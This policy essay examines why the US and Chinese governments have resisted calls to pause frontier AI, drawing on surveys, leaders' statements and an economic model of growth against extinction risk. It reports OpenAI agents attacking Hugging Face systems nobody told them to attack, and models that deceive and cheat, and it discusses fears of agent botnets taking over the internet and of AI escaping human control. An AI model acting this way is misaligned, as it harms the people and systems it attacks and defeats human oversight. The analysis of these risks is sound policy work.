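Expert forecasts of AI "catastrophe" can include events far less severe than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

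### Chinese scientists

Several leading Chinese scientists have endorsed the extinction warning. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist and another Turing Award winner, met the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and others in Beijing. In a joint statement that Hinton also signed, they warned that unsafe AI might pose existential risks within our lifetimes.

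This shows that the concern is not purely Western and that Chinese leaders can hear it from people they respect, but not how common it is in China. Many Chinese researchers publish at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its survey respondents, but the survey's headline figures combine all countries. Chinese scientists may find it easier to sign a statement about humanity in general than to criticize a national program, so their silence about a pause is only weak evidence that they oppose one.

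### American security specialists

The best evidence about officials comes from Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or former US government employees, including retired generals and former National Security Council directors. About one in six of those with government experience had worked for Congress, as members, staff or employees of its support agencies. That is far too few to draw conclusions about legislators.

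Most respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. They were more worried about lesser disasters. About a quarter gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Most therefore seem to think AI could escape control in some sense without killing everyone.

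| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or equally severe loss of power, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or equally severe loss of power, no date | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
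| US security specialists | April to July 2026 | Extinction caused by AI within 50 years | Below 1% |

The security specialists' estimate of extinction risk is well below 5.5 percent, the level at which a joint pause became attractive in the worked example. If extinction were their only concern, many of them would race even against a rival they trusted. But a leader might also want a pause to prevent tens of millions of deaths, and a large minority of the specialists gave much higher figures for that risk.

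Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead emphasize that 61 percent of respondents who answered both questions rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so that is about 34 of the 111. The 61 percent also includes the 16 percent who chose the same range for both answers, some of whom may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. A quarter of those asked about an acceptable level said they were too uncertain to name one.

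The sample probably leans toward people who are concerned about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, supported the survey, and people who think AI policy is important were more likely to take part. Even so, most respondents thought extinction very unlikely. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), by one of the survey's leaders, points out that responses closed just before the world learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asking the same people again would show whether an incident of that size changes officials' minds.

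In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged a technical risk but accepted it for the sake of speed, as the security explanation would predict. The strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It gives no probabilities, and imperfect alignment covers many failures much smaller than extinction.

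### What Trump says about the risk

Trump's public answers about extinction changed tone between September and November 2026, but he never described it as a serious possibility. On September 10, a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about it. "No, I don't have any," he replied, adding that his concern was failing to "win AI", according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He said the United States was about a year ahead of China. Three days later, asked whether he was making light of people's fears, he said "I'm not downplaying" and predicted that AI would do much more good than bad, according to The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing ‘60 Minutes’ Hire Debuts With Startling TV Message*.

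That same month, Trump phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump said that AI would not be "taking over the rest of the world" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express. A takeover by machines is the main way that people who fear extinction from AI expect it to happen. Trump also said that critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China.

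At the United Nations later in September, Trump explained his doubt by saying that the people who now warned that AI would kill everyone had earlier predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Mint's opinion column *Trump is in denial about AI’s danger* quotes the passage and calls his position ignorant. Failed predictions are a reason to trust a forecaster less, but Hinton and the AI companies' own researchers are not known for predicting the effects of climate change.

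Ross Douthat of CBS recorded an interview with Trump on November 6. When Douthat mentioned that the heads of AI companies themselves spoke of a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Trump replied that China would have AI anyway, according to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*. Sources differ on who then raised the idea that beating China made the risk worth taking. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) attributes the argument to Trump, while Financial Express presents it as Douthat's question. Douthat next asked whether Trump thought the risk was not real, and Trump said it was "not nearly as real" as people in the industry say.

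Trump accepted disbelief when given a choice between the two explanations, though he had raised China before anyone asked about it. "Not nearly as real" could mean a risk of 5 percent or one of almost nothing. He also said the risk could be managed, claiming as an example that the Justice Department had told the head of a large AI company to get ready for jail and that the man had changed course. Nobody has confirmed the story, but it suggests that the danger he has in mind is people misusing AI. The threat of prison can deter an executive from doing that, but it would have no effect on a system that had already escaped human control.

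Trump claims a one-year lead over China, longer than the six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimates. If he took the warnings about extinction seriously but feared China more, the longer lead would give him more room for caution. He has not used it as an argument for slowing down. This is only slight evidence that he disbelieves the warnings, because a president who wanted as large a lead as possible would behave the same way even if he believed them.

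Other elected Americans are more alarmed. AP reports that in December 2026 Senator Sanders told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many leading experts say humans cannot control. His ban on superintelligence would follow from that belief. His views show that some politicians accept the warnings, but not how many do.

### What Xi and his officials mean by control

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities but also risks that China had not faced before. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would stay safe, reliable and controllable. His remarks were more cautious than anything Trump said in the autumn of 2026. Xi did not estimate the size of the risks or mention extinction.

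Xi's language is easy to misread in English. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, such as preventing accidents, and security, such as protecting the state. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. In the same speech, Xi wanted China to build chips and basic software that were "independent and controllable", meaning that foreigners could not cut them off. An official who promises controllable AI may be thinking of the risk of a model resisting its operators, a chatbot criticizing the party, or an American supplier cutting China off.

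If Beijing mainly fears political instability, it can censor models, license services and punish companies while developers keep making the models more capable. It has a reason to pause development only if it fears that nobody can control more capable systems. It is hard to tell which fear lies behind the article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in 2026, because his ministry is responsible for protecting the party's hold on power and has a reason to treat AI as a political threat whatever it thinks of extinction.

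Chinese officials have at least considered loss of control in the stronger sense. In September 2024, a government standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that listed, among possible future dangers, an AI that acquires resources on its own and tries to take control from humans. But the committee does not speak for Xi, and it listed many possible risks without saying which it thought likely. So there is good evidence that people in the Chinese government know about the idea, but little about whether the country's leaders believe it.

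### Voters

American voters seem more worried than their president. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A larger share, 63 percent, thought humans were likely to lose control of AI. In a poll published in September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports. In another poll that September, by AP-NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP.

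An answer of "likely" literally means a probability above 50 percent, far higher than the typical AI researcher's estimate, but few people probably meant it that way. SmarterArticles points out that respondents who expected AI to destroy humanity kept using it, and that 85 percent of chatbot users in the YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Polls like this measure unease fairly well but are a poor guide to what people would give up to reduce the risk.

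In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States against China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Respondents to the question about rules were not told that China would continue at full speed, so the results don't show how many Americans would accept falling behind.

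Chinese citizens are much more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's AI Index, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos questioned people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Respondents in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology that the government promotes. The question was about everyday products, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. There is no good measure of how many Chinese people fear extinction from AI or how they would react to a joint pause with the United States.

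### Why leaders and researchers disagree

Trump appears to think the risk is well below the typical AI researcher's estimate, and Xi has not said how large he thinks it is. Neither has given a probability, so the size of the gap between their estimates and researchers' is unknown. Leaders could have reached their views in several ways, each with different implications for a pause, so the gap alone does not show that they are ignoring the evidence.

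Leaders may know too little about the risk. By November Trump had heard the warning from reporters, and Douthat had put the 10 percent figure to him, so he knows that experts are worried. But he may never have heard a full argument for why advanced AI might escape control. Nearly all the security specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said their own community underestimates how fast AI is improving. If lack of knowledge is the problem, a detailed briefing should change a leader's estimate of the risk, and officials who work closely with frontier models should be more worried than colleagues of similar rank who don't.

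Yet a well-informed person can find the same evidence unconvincing, as most superforecasters did after months of argument. An unconvinced leader should be able to name something that would change his mind, such as a model resisting shutdown outside a test, and should become more worried if it happens. The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the disagreement, because a skeptic can see it as a security failure that engineers will fix.

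Public statements may also conceal what a leader believes. Trump has reasons to sound calm, since AI companies support the stock market and an anxious president might seem easier to push in talks with China. Coxon accused company executives of toning down their language in the press while they "express fear privately", according to International Business Times. Records of private meetings are the best check. In 1962 the White House note-taker's account showed that Kennedy's advisers really were unconcerned about radiation in milk. Until such records appear, quiet spending on ways to control AI, or private approaches to Beijing about losing control of it, would be signs that Trump is more worried than he admits.

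The last possibility is that leaders believe what suits their policy. A president who has promised to win the AI race would find it painful to accept that winning might kill everyone, and may sincerely decide that the warnings are exaggerated. Trump's answers fit this, because he repeatedly responds to questions about extinction by talking about China. But the chance that AI escapes control does not depend on whether a president wants to win, so a change in his policy should not change his estimate of it. If he became more worried after a deal made restraint easier, that would suggest that his policy had been shaping his belief. Researchers can be biased too, toward thinking the danger is large if they have built a career on AI safety, or small if they earn a high salary building AI.

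If policy shapes belief, the inequality *p* × *D* < *S* + *E* is too simple, because it treats the amount of risk a pause would remove (*p*) and the fear of the rival (*S*) as independent. Fear of China could be lowering *p* by making the warnings unwelcome. A Chinese pause that American inspectors could check would then both reduce *S* and make the warnings easier for an American president to believe. Even a president who had dismissed them for years might accept a joint pause.

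## Economic gains as a reason not to pause

A leader who believed the extinction warnings and trusted the rival to stop might still refuse a pause because AI makes the country richer. In the inequality *p* × *D* < *S* + *E*, *E* is the economic gains that a pause would postpone or forgo. Leaders often talk about those gains, but halting new frontier models would sacrifice only some of them.

### What leaders say AI is worth

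In November 2025, Trump called AI investment a "Growth Engine" and complained that state regulation threatened it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote on Truth Social, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He has used "Golden Goose" to refer to AI data centers, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*.

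Trump's other posts that day gave different reasons for the same policy. In the longest, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that AI and data centers would be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". In another, he said only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). These posts make his golden goose remark weak evidence that money is the main obstacle to a pause, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary sees no risk to weigh against the economic gains.

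Later that month, Trump promised never to stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. In Shenzhen in November, he said AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

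Trump was more specific in his CBS interview. He praised West Virginia for welcoming data centers and said that losing to China would mean giving up a large source of revenue, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). When Douthat raised Musk's prediction that AI would create so much wealth that many people would not need to work, Trump did not endorse it and returned to the local benefits of data centers. He seems to care most about gains that arrive during his term.

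Trump also told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. That condition concerns rank rather than output, but he also describes falling behind as a loss of revenue, so part of *E* depends on what China does. If only the United States stopped, Chinese companies could take American companies' customers. A joint pause would protect that revenue and postpone only the gains from better models.

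China's government, too, has presented AI as a new source of growth since its 2017 plan. Yet when the foreign ministry responded to the September call for a slowdown, it spoke of the "well-being of all humanity" and warned against "fearmongering", but did not mention lost growth in the remarks quoted by NDTV Profit. This is only slight evidence that growth matters less to Beijing, because diplomats rarely defend a policy by saying how much money it brings in.

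### What AI has added so far

According to Nam's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, AI helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4 percent between July and September 2026. AI's share of that growth is harder to estimate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4 percent of the economy. Other economists estimate that AI's share was much smaller, mainly because they treat imports differently or make different guesses about what would have happened without the AI boom.

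Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers, including $60 billion for chips and equipment from abroad. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion, so the spending directly adds $40 billion to GDP. An economist who counts the investment without subtracting the imports will report two and a half times that amount.

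The boom also uses money, workers and electricity that other industries could have used. Furman thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and power prices might have produced, very roughly, half as much growth in other industries. Spending on equipment and software also includes many purchases that have little to do with AI.

Most of the gain that shows up clearly in these figures comes from building data centers. This construction adds to GDP as it happens, whether or not the data centers ever earn back their cost, and Nam notes that investors have begun to question whether the spending will pay off soon. The benefits of using AI are harder to measure. A lawyer who uses it to finish a contract in half the time raises GDP only if she does something else of value with the hours she saves.

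Trump's and the AI companies' promises of prosperity are mostly forecasts about future models. The gains could be far larger than any that economists have measured, but a leader who cites them is relying on a prediction, just as someone who warns of extinction is.

### How investors reacted to talk of a slowdown

September 14 was also the first day of trading after Amodei's essay. Roytburg reports that shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell more than 3 percent, and a headline on NDTV Profit put the losses at Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk at up to 7 percent. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) points out that slower construction would reduce demand for chips and building materials.

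Other technology shares rose. Meta and Alphabet gained, perhaps because companies that buy chips could spend less if the race slowed. CrowdStrike and other cybersecurity firms rose by 15 percent or more. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that regulation would help the largest AI developers because they can afford lawyers and safety teams that smaller competitors can't. Investors were reacting to a nonbinding essay, and they apparently expected a slowdown to move profits from some companies to others without destroying the value of the whole industry.

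A much larger fall came on November 5, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 5.5 percent and the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent. Seven of the biggest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). Estimates of the total loss range from Nam's figure of more than $2 trillion to Trump's claim of $3 trillion.

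Several factors contributed to that figure, so it does not measure the cost of restraint alone. Many investors were worried about data centers in particular. The incoming governor of Texas had promised to halt approvals for new ones until the state had protections for water and electricity, and Mollman cites an estimate that Texas has 27 percent of the country's planned data center capacity. The Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Blames Democratic Win For $3T Stock Market Rout*, argued that markets had largely expected the election result and that forced selling by heavily indebted investors may have made the fall worse. Share prices recovered a little the next day. Revell's *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) reports that analysts still expected companies to keep spending heavily on AI in 2027.

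Share prices also measure expected profits rather than what a country produces, but a politician may care about them more. Millions of Americans own AI shares through their retirement accounts, and in *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), Trump told CBS News that the country had "the highest stock market in history". The loss from a pause would appear in those accounts within hours, and no president could prove he deserved credit for a disaster that the pause prevented.

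### Weighing growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk a society should accept for faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) addresses the same problem.

The core of Jones's argument needs only a few quantities. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop, keeping the wealth it has gained. Let *v* be the value that people put on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction *g* and puts everything at risk with probability δ, so it is worth having as long as

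*g* > δ × *v*.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and each extra dollar does less for them. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. When γ is 2, each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter.

If the growth rate is 10 percent, the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, society should stop when this ratio, *v*, reaches 10.

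| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With the lowest risk aversion, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with slightly more risk aversion it stops developing AI within five years. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about a pause if one cares much more than the other about being rich instead of comfortable.

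All three societies in the table should stop at once if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent, which is the 10 percent growth rate divided by 6. Hinton's figure of 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, below that limit. But slower growth lowers the limit. If AI adds only one percentage point a year to consumption, society should not use it at all unless the yearly risk is below 0.17 percent. Accepting Hinton's level of risk on economic grounds would therefore require growth far faster than the American economy has shown so far.

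Longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes can, as Jones also argues. Additional years do not lose their value the way additional dollars do. Someone with 40 years left to live who would gain another 40 from AI medicine might reasonably accept any chance of death below 50 percent. But this calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay in medicine would not.

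The model overstates the economic loss from a pause. Stopping in the model means giving up growth from AI forever, while a pause would postpone that growth and might give researchers time to make the next AI systems safer. This simple version also leaves out rivals, so a government can't use it to decide what to do if China carries on.

Believing in the danger does not always make people more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a paper arguing that people who acknowledge an extinction risk have less incentive to prevent it. This is possibly because people who expect the world to end anyway have less to gain from giving up income now for the sake of later years.

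### What a frontier pause would give up

If frontier development paused, businesses could keep adopting existing models, and programmers could keep building products on them. Companies usually take years to reorganize around a new technology, so many of the gains from today's AI would still arrive during the pause. Data centers would still be needed, because running a model for millions of customers takes a lot of computing power.

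A pause would deprive companies of the income from better models and remove much of the reason to build more data centers. The losses from building fewer data centers would come sooner and would fall mostly on chipmakers, construction firms and their shareholders. Those firms know exactly what they would lose, so they have a strong reason to lobby against a pause. Far more people would benefit from lower risk, but they are much less organized.

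A rough calculation shows how large an economic loss a country might avoid by refusing a pause. If new frontier models would have raised annual growth by one percentage point in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, a three-year pause would leave yearly output about 3 percent lower, a gap of $900 billion. If that gap lasted another ten years, the country would lose about $11 trillion in all.

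Suppose an American life is worth $10 million, somewhat less than the figure US regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The lives of 340 million Americans would then be worth $3,400 trillion, and the pause would pay for itself if it cut the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point.

This threshold is low compared with AI researchers' estimates of the risk. Their median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 percent, though that also covered permanent loss of human power, and a pause that removed one thirtieth of such a risk would be worth its economic cost. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, so a pause would have to remove more than four-fifths of that risk to be worthwhile. A leader who expected new models to add five percentage points to annual growth would want a pause to reduce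 the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the total risk estimated by most of the American security specialists surveyed in 2026.

These figures are crude. Regulators estimate the value of a life from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, and nobody knows whether that value applies to extinction. The figures also leave out foreigners and future generations, which may make the pause look less worthwhile than it is. But if developers resumed after three years with no better safety methods, the pause would have delayed the risk without reducing it much, and *p* would be close to zero however dangerous AI was.

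Economic gains can be enough reason for a leader not to pause, but mainly when the leader also thinks the risk is small, expects very fast growth, or doubts that a pause would make AI safer. For a leader who shared the typical researcher's view of the danger and thought a three-year pause would make a real difference to safety, one extra percentage point of growth would not be nearly enough reason to reject one.

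### When governments accept losses

Both governments have given up money when they thought something more important was at stake. The United States did so with its export controls on chips and its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

Trump's clearest example of putting security ahead of the economy is the war with Iran. Gasoline prices rose by 44 percent between the start of the war in February and mid-September, according to Roytburg. Trump told CBS News that voters disliked both the war and the prices, but that he would "emphatic[ally]" do it again because Iran could not be allowed to have a nuclear weapon. He conceded that it was perhaps not a good decision "for today and tomorrow". A president who thinks this way will accept economic and political losses to prevent a future disaster if he believes the threat is real.

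His statement is some evidence that he would sometimes trade growth for safety, but the comparison with AI has limits. The war had already done most of its economic damage when he said this, and few presidents admit that a war was a mistake. Iran is also a foreign enemy, whereas an American AI company that loses control of its model is one of the businesses he wants to promote.

China has done similar things for political control. In November 2020, its regulators stopped the initial public offering of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. The following July, the government barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which wiped out most of a large industry. Neither decision involved a rival that stood to gain. Both suggest that the government would not refuse a pause just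 because Chinese companies would lose money, though it might if it thought the whole economy would suffer.

### Jobs, electricity and votes

Economic interests can also favor restraint. A worker who expects AI to take her job has little reason to see AI-driven growth as a gain. The Korea Times listed job losses among voters' worries before the November elections. That September, Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety and explain what they would do if AI displaced workers, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

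The backlash at the polls was mostly about data centers, though. Mollman reports that voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on them and supported a restriction or ban in all but one. People worried about electricity bills, water and the incentives developers received. Roytburg cites a survey in which 61 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. ACS's *Tech shares hammered as US voters reject data centres* cites a CNN poll of nearly 80,000 voters in which AI and data centers were among the issues that decided votes.

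Local limits like these could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but they are a poor substitute for a pause because developers can build in another state or country. Trump has complained that Google wants to put a large facility in Finland because American permits are too hard to get. A frontier pause would not do much for workers worried about their jobs, since companies could keep replacing them with existing models. Someone who mainly fears unemployment might prefer a tax on AI companies or better support for people who lose their jobs.

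Trump has responded to the opposition by proposing that communities get a larger share of the money. In August he warned that places that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". By October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend", and in November he said he wanted new data centers to have their own power plants and sell the surplus electricity. The day after the November sell-off, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would turn down the riches. He can veto any bill the new Congress passes to slow AI development.

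## Calls for a pause and the two governments' replies, 2023 to December 2026

People have been asking governments to stop or slow AI development since early 2023. When a government refuses, the reasons it gives and the conditions it sets can help show why, which the refusal alone does not.

### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked that outsiders be able to verify the pause, and that governments impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No major developer paused, and no government required one to.

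The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, asked for much less in May 2023. It published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so a company or government could agree with it without changing its plans.

Both governments made rules in 2023, but neither limited how capable AI could become. In October, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to get a security assessment before releasing to the public any chatbot or similar service that could sway opinion.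 The rules don't cover systems that a company doesn't release to the public.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Neither government adopted the ban. Seven weeks after the statement, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

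The refusal of 2023 is weak evidence about motives, since a leader could have taken extinction seriously and still turned down a six-month pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On his account, *p*, the amount by which a pause would cut the chance of disaster, was therefore small in 2023, even if the danger was real.

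### The appeal of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. AI company employees called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted its title as the name for his own goal. Anthropic had already stopped some training for several weeks, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models later, in September. Neither company waited for a Chinese developer to do the same, although such short halts put little of the American lead at risk.

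In his essay of September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

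He also said developers would use the extra time to study faults directly in current models, which can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he argued that companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead.

The other company heads who backed him meant different things. Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without affecting the race inside the laboratories.

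Some critics objected to a leading AI company asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A company in first place stands to gain from a rule that slows everyone equally, whether or not it believes the warnings.

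### Washington's reply

Trump answered on September 13 that "whoever wins AI, wins". In a post the next day, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He treated the companies' call for regulation as suspicious, although a warning is normally more believable when it costs the speaker money. His premise that regulation would ruin them is also doubtful, because rules that a rich company can easily follow may hurt its smaller competitors more. The post is better evidence that he distrusts the people giving the warning than that he has weighed what they say.

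On September 22 he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Disbelief in an AI takeover explains Trump's September replies better than fear of China does. Taken alone, the replies support the security explanation, since he talks about AI almost entirely as a contest. But he was also calling the idea of a takeover a hoax, and he did not say in any of the replies that the United States would slow down if China did. A president worried only about China could have made that offer, and the timing was convenient because Xi was due in Washington two days later. Trump may have been keeping the offer for the private talks, though those produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and no limit on capabilities.

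Congress was slow for more ordinary reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that lawmakers could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. Some House Democrats asked him to postpone a recess due to last until early November, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a 269-page AI bill, then split it into 11 smaller bills because the original would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". With this process, Congress would struggle to pass a pause even if most members wanted one.

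Most organized lobbying sought something milder than a pause. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, compulsory independent testing and protection for stricter state laws. They wrote that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential" risks and described their requests as a minimum, but they did not ask for a halt. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter.

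### Beijing's reply

On September 14 reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about Amodei's essay. He said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. He did not directly answer whether China would slow down, so headlines that announced a Chinese refusal overstated his reply.

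It isn't clear which fear he meant. He may have meant the warnings about extinction. But Amodei had also warned that everyone, including Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, and had urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese diplomat could call that fearmongering without having a view on whether AI might escape control.

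In an editorial the day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Alberto attributes that phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but it comes from the editorial. The party controls the newspaper, so the editorial shows which arguments officials were happy to see in print, but not what Xi would accept in a negotiation.

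Relations were already bad that week. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also kept China short of computing power.

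Her question points to the best reading of Beijing's reply. Amodei was asking China to slow down while it stayed behind in chips, and a government that fears its rival would naturally object to those terms. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Beijing's reply therefore supports the security explanation more than Trump's does, but only weakly, because officials who thought the danger was imaginary, or who only wanted economic growth, could have made the same complaint to avoid the subject. An American proposal without chip controls would make it harder for such officials to do so.

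### A bill for a pause and an accord without one

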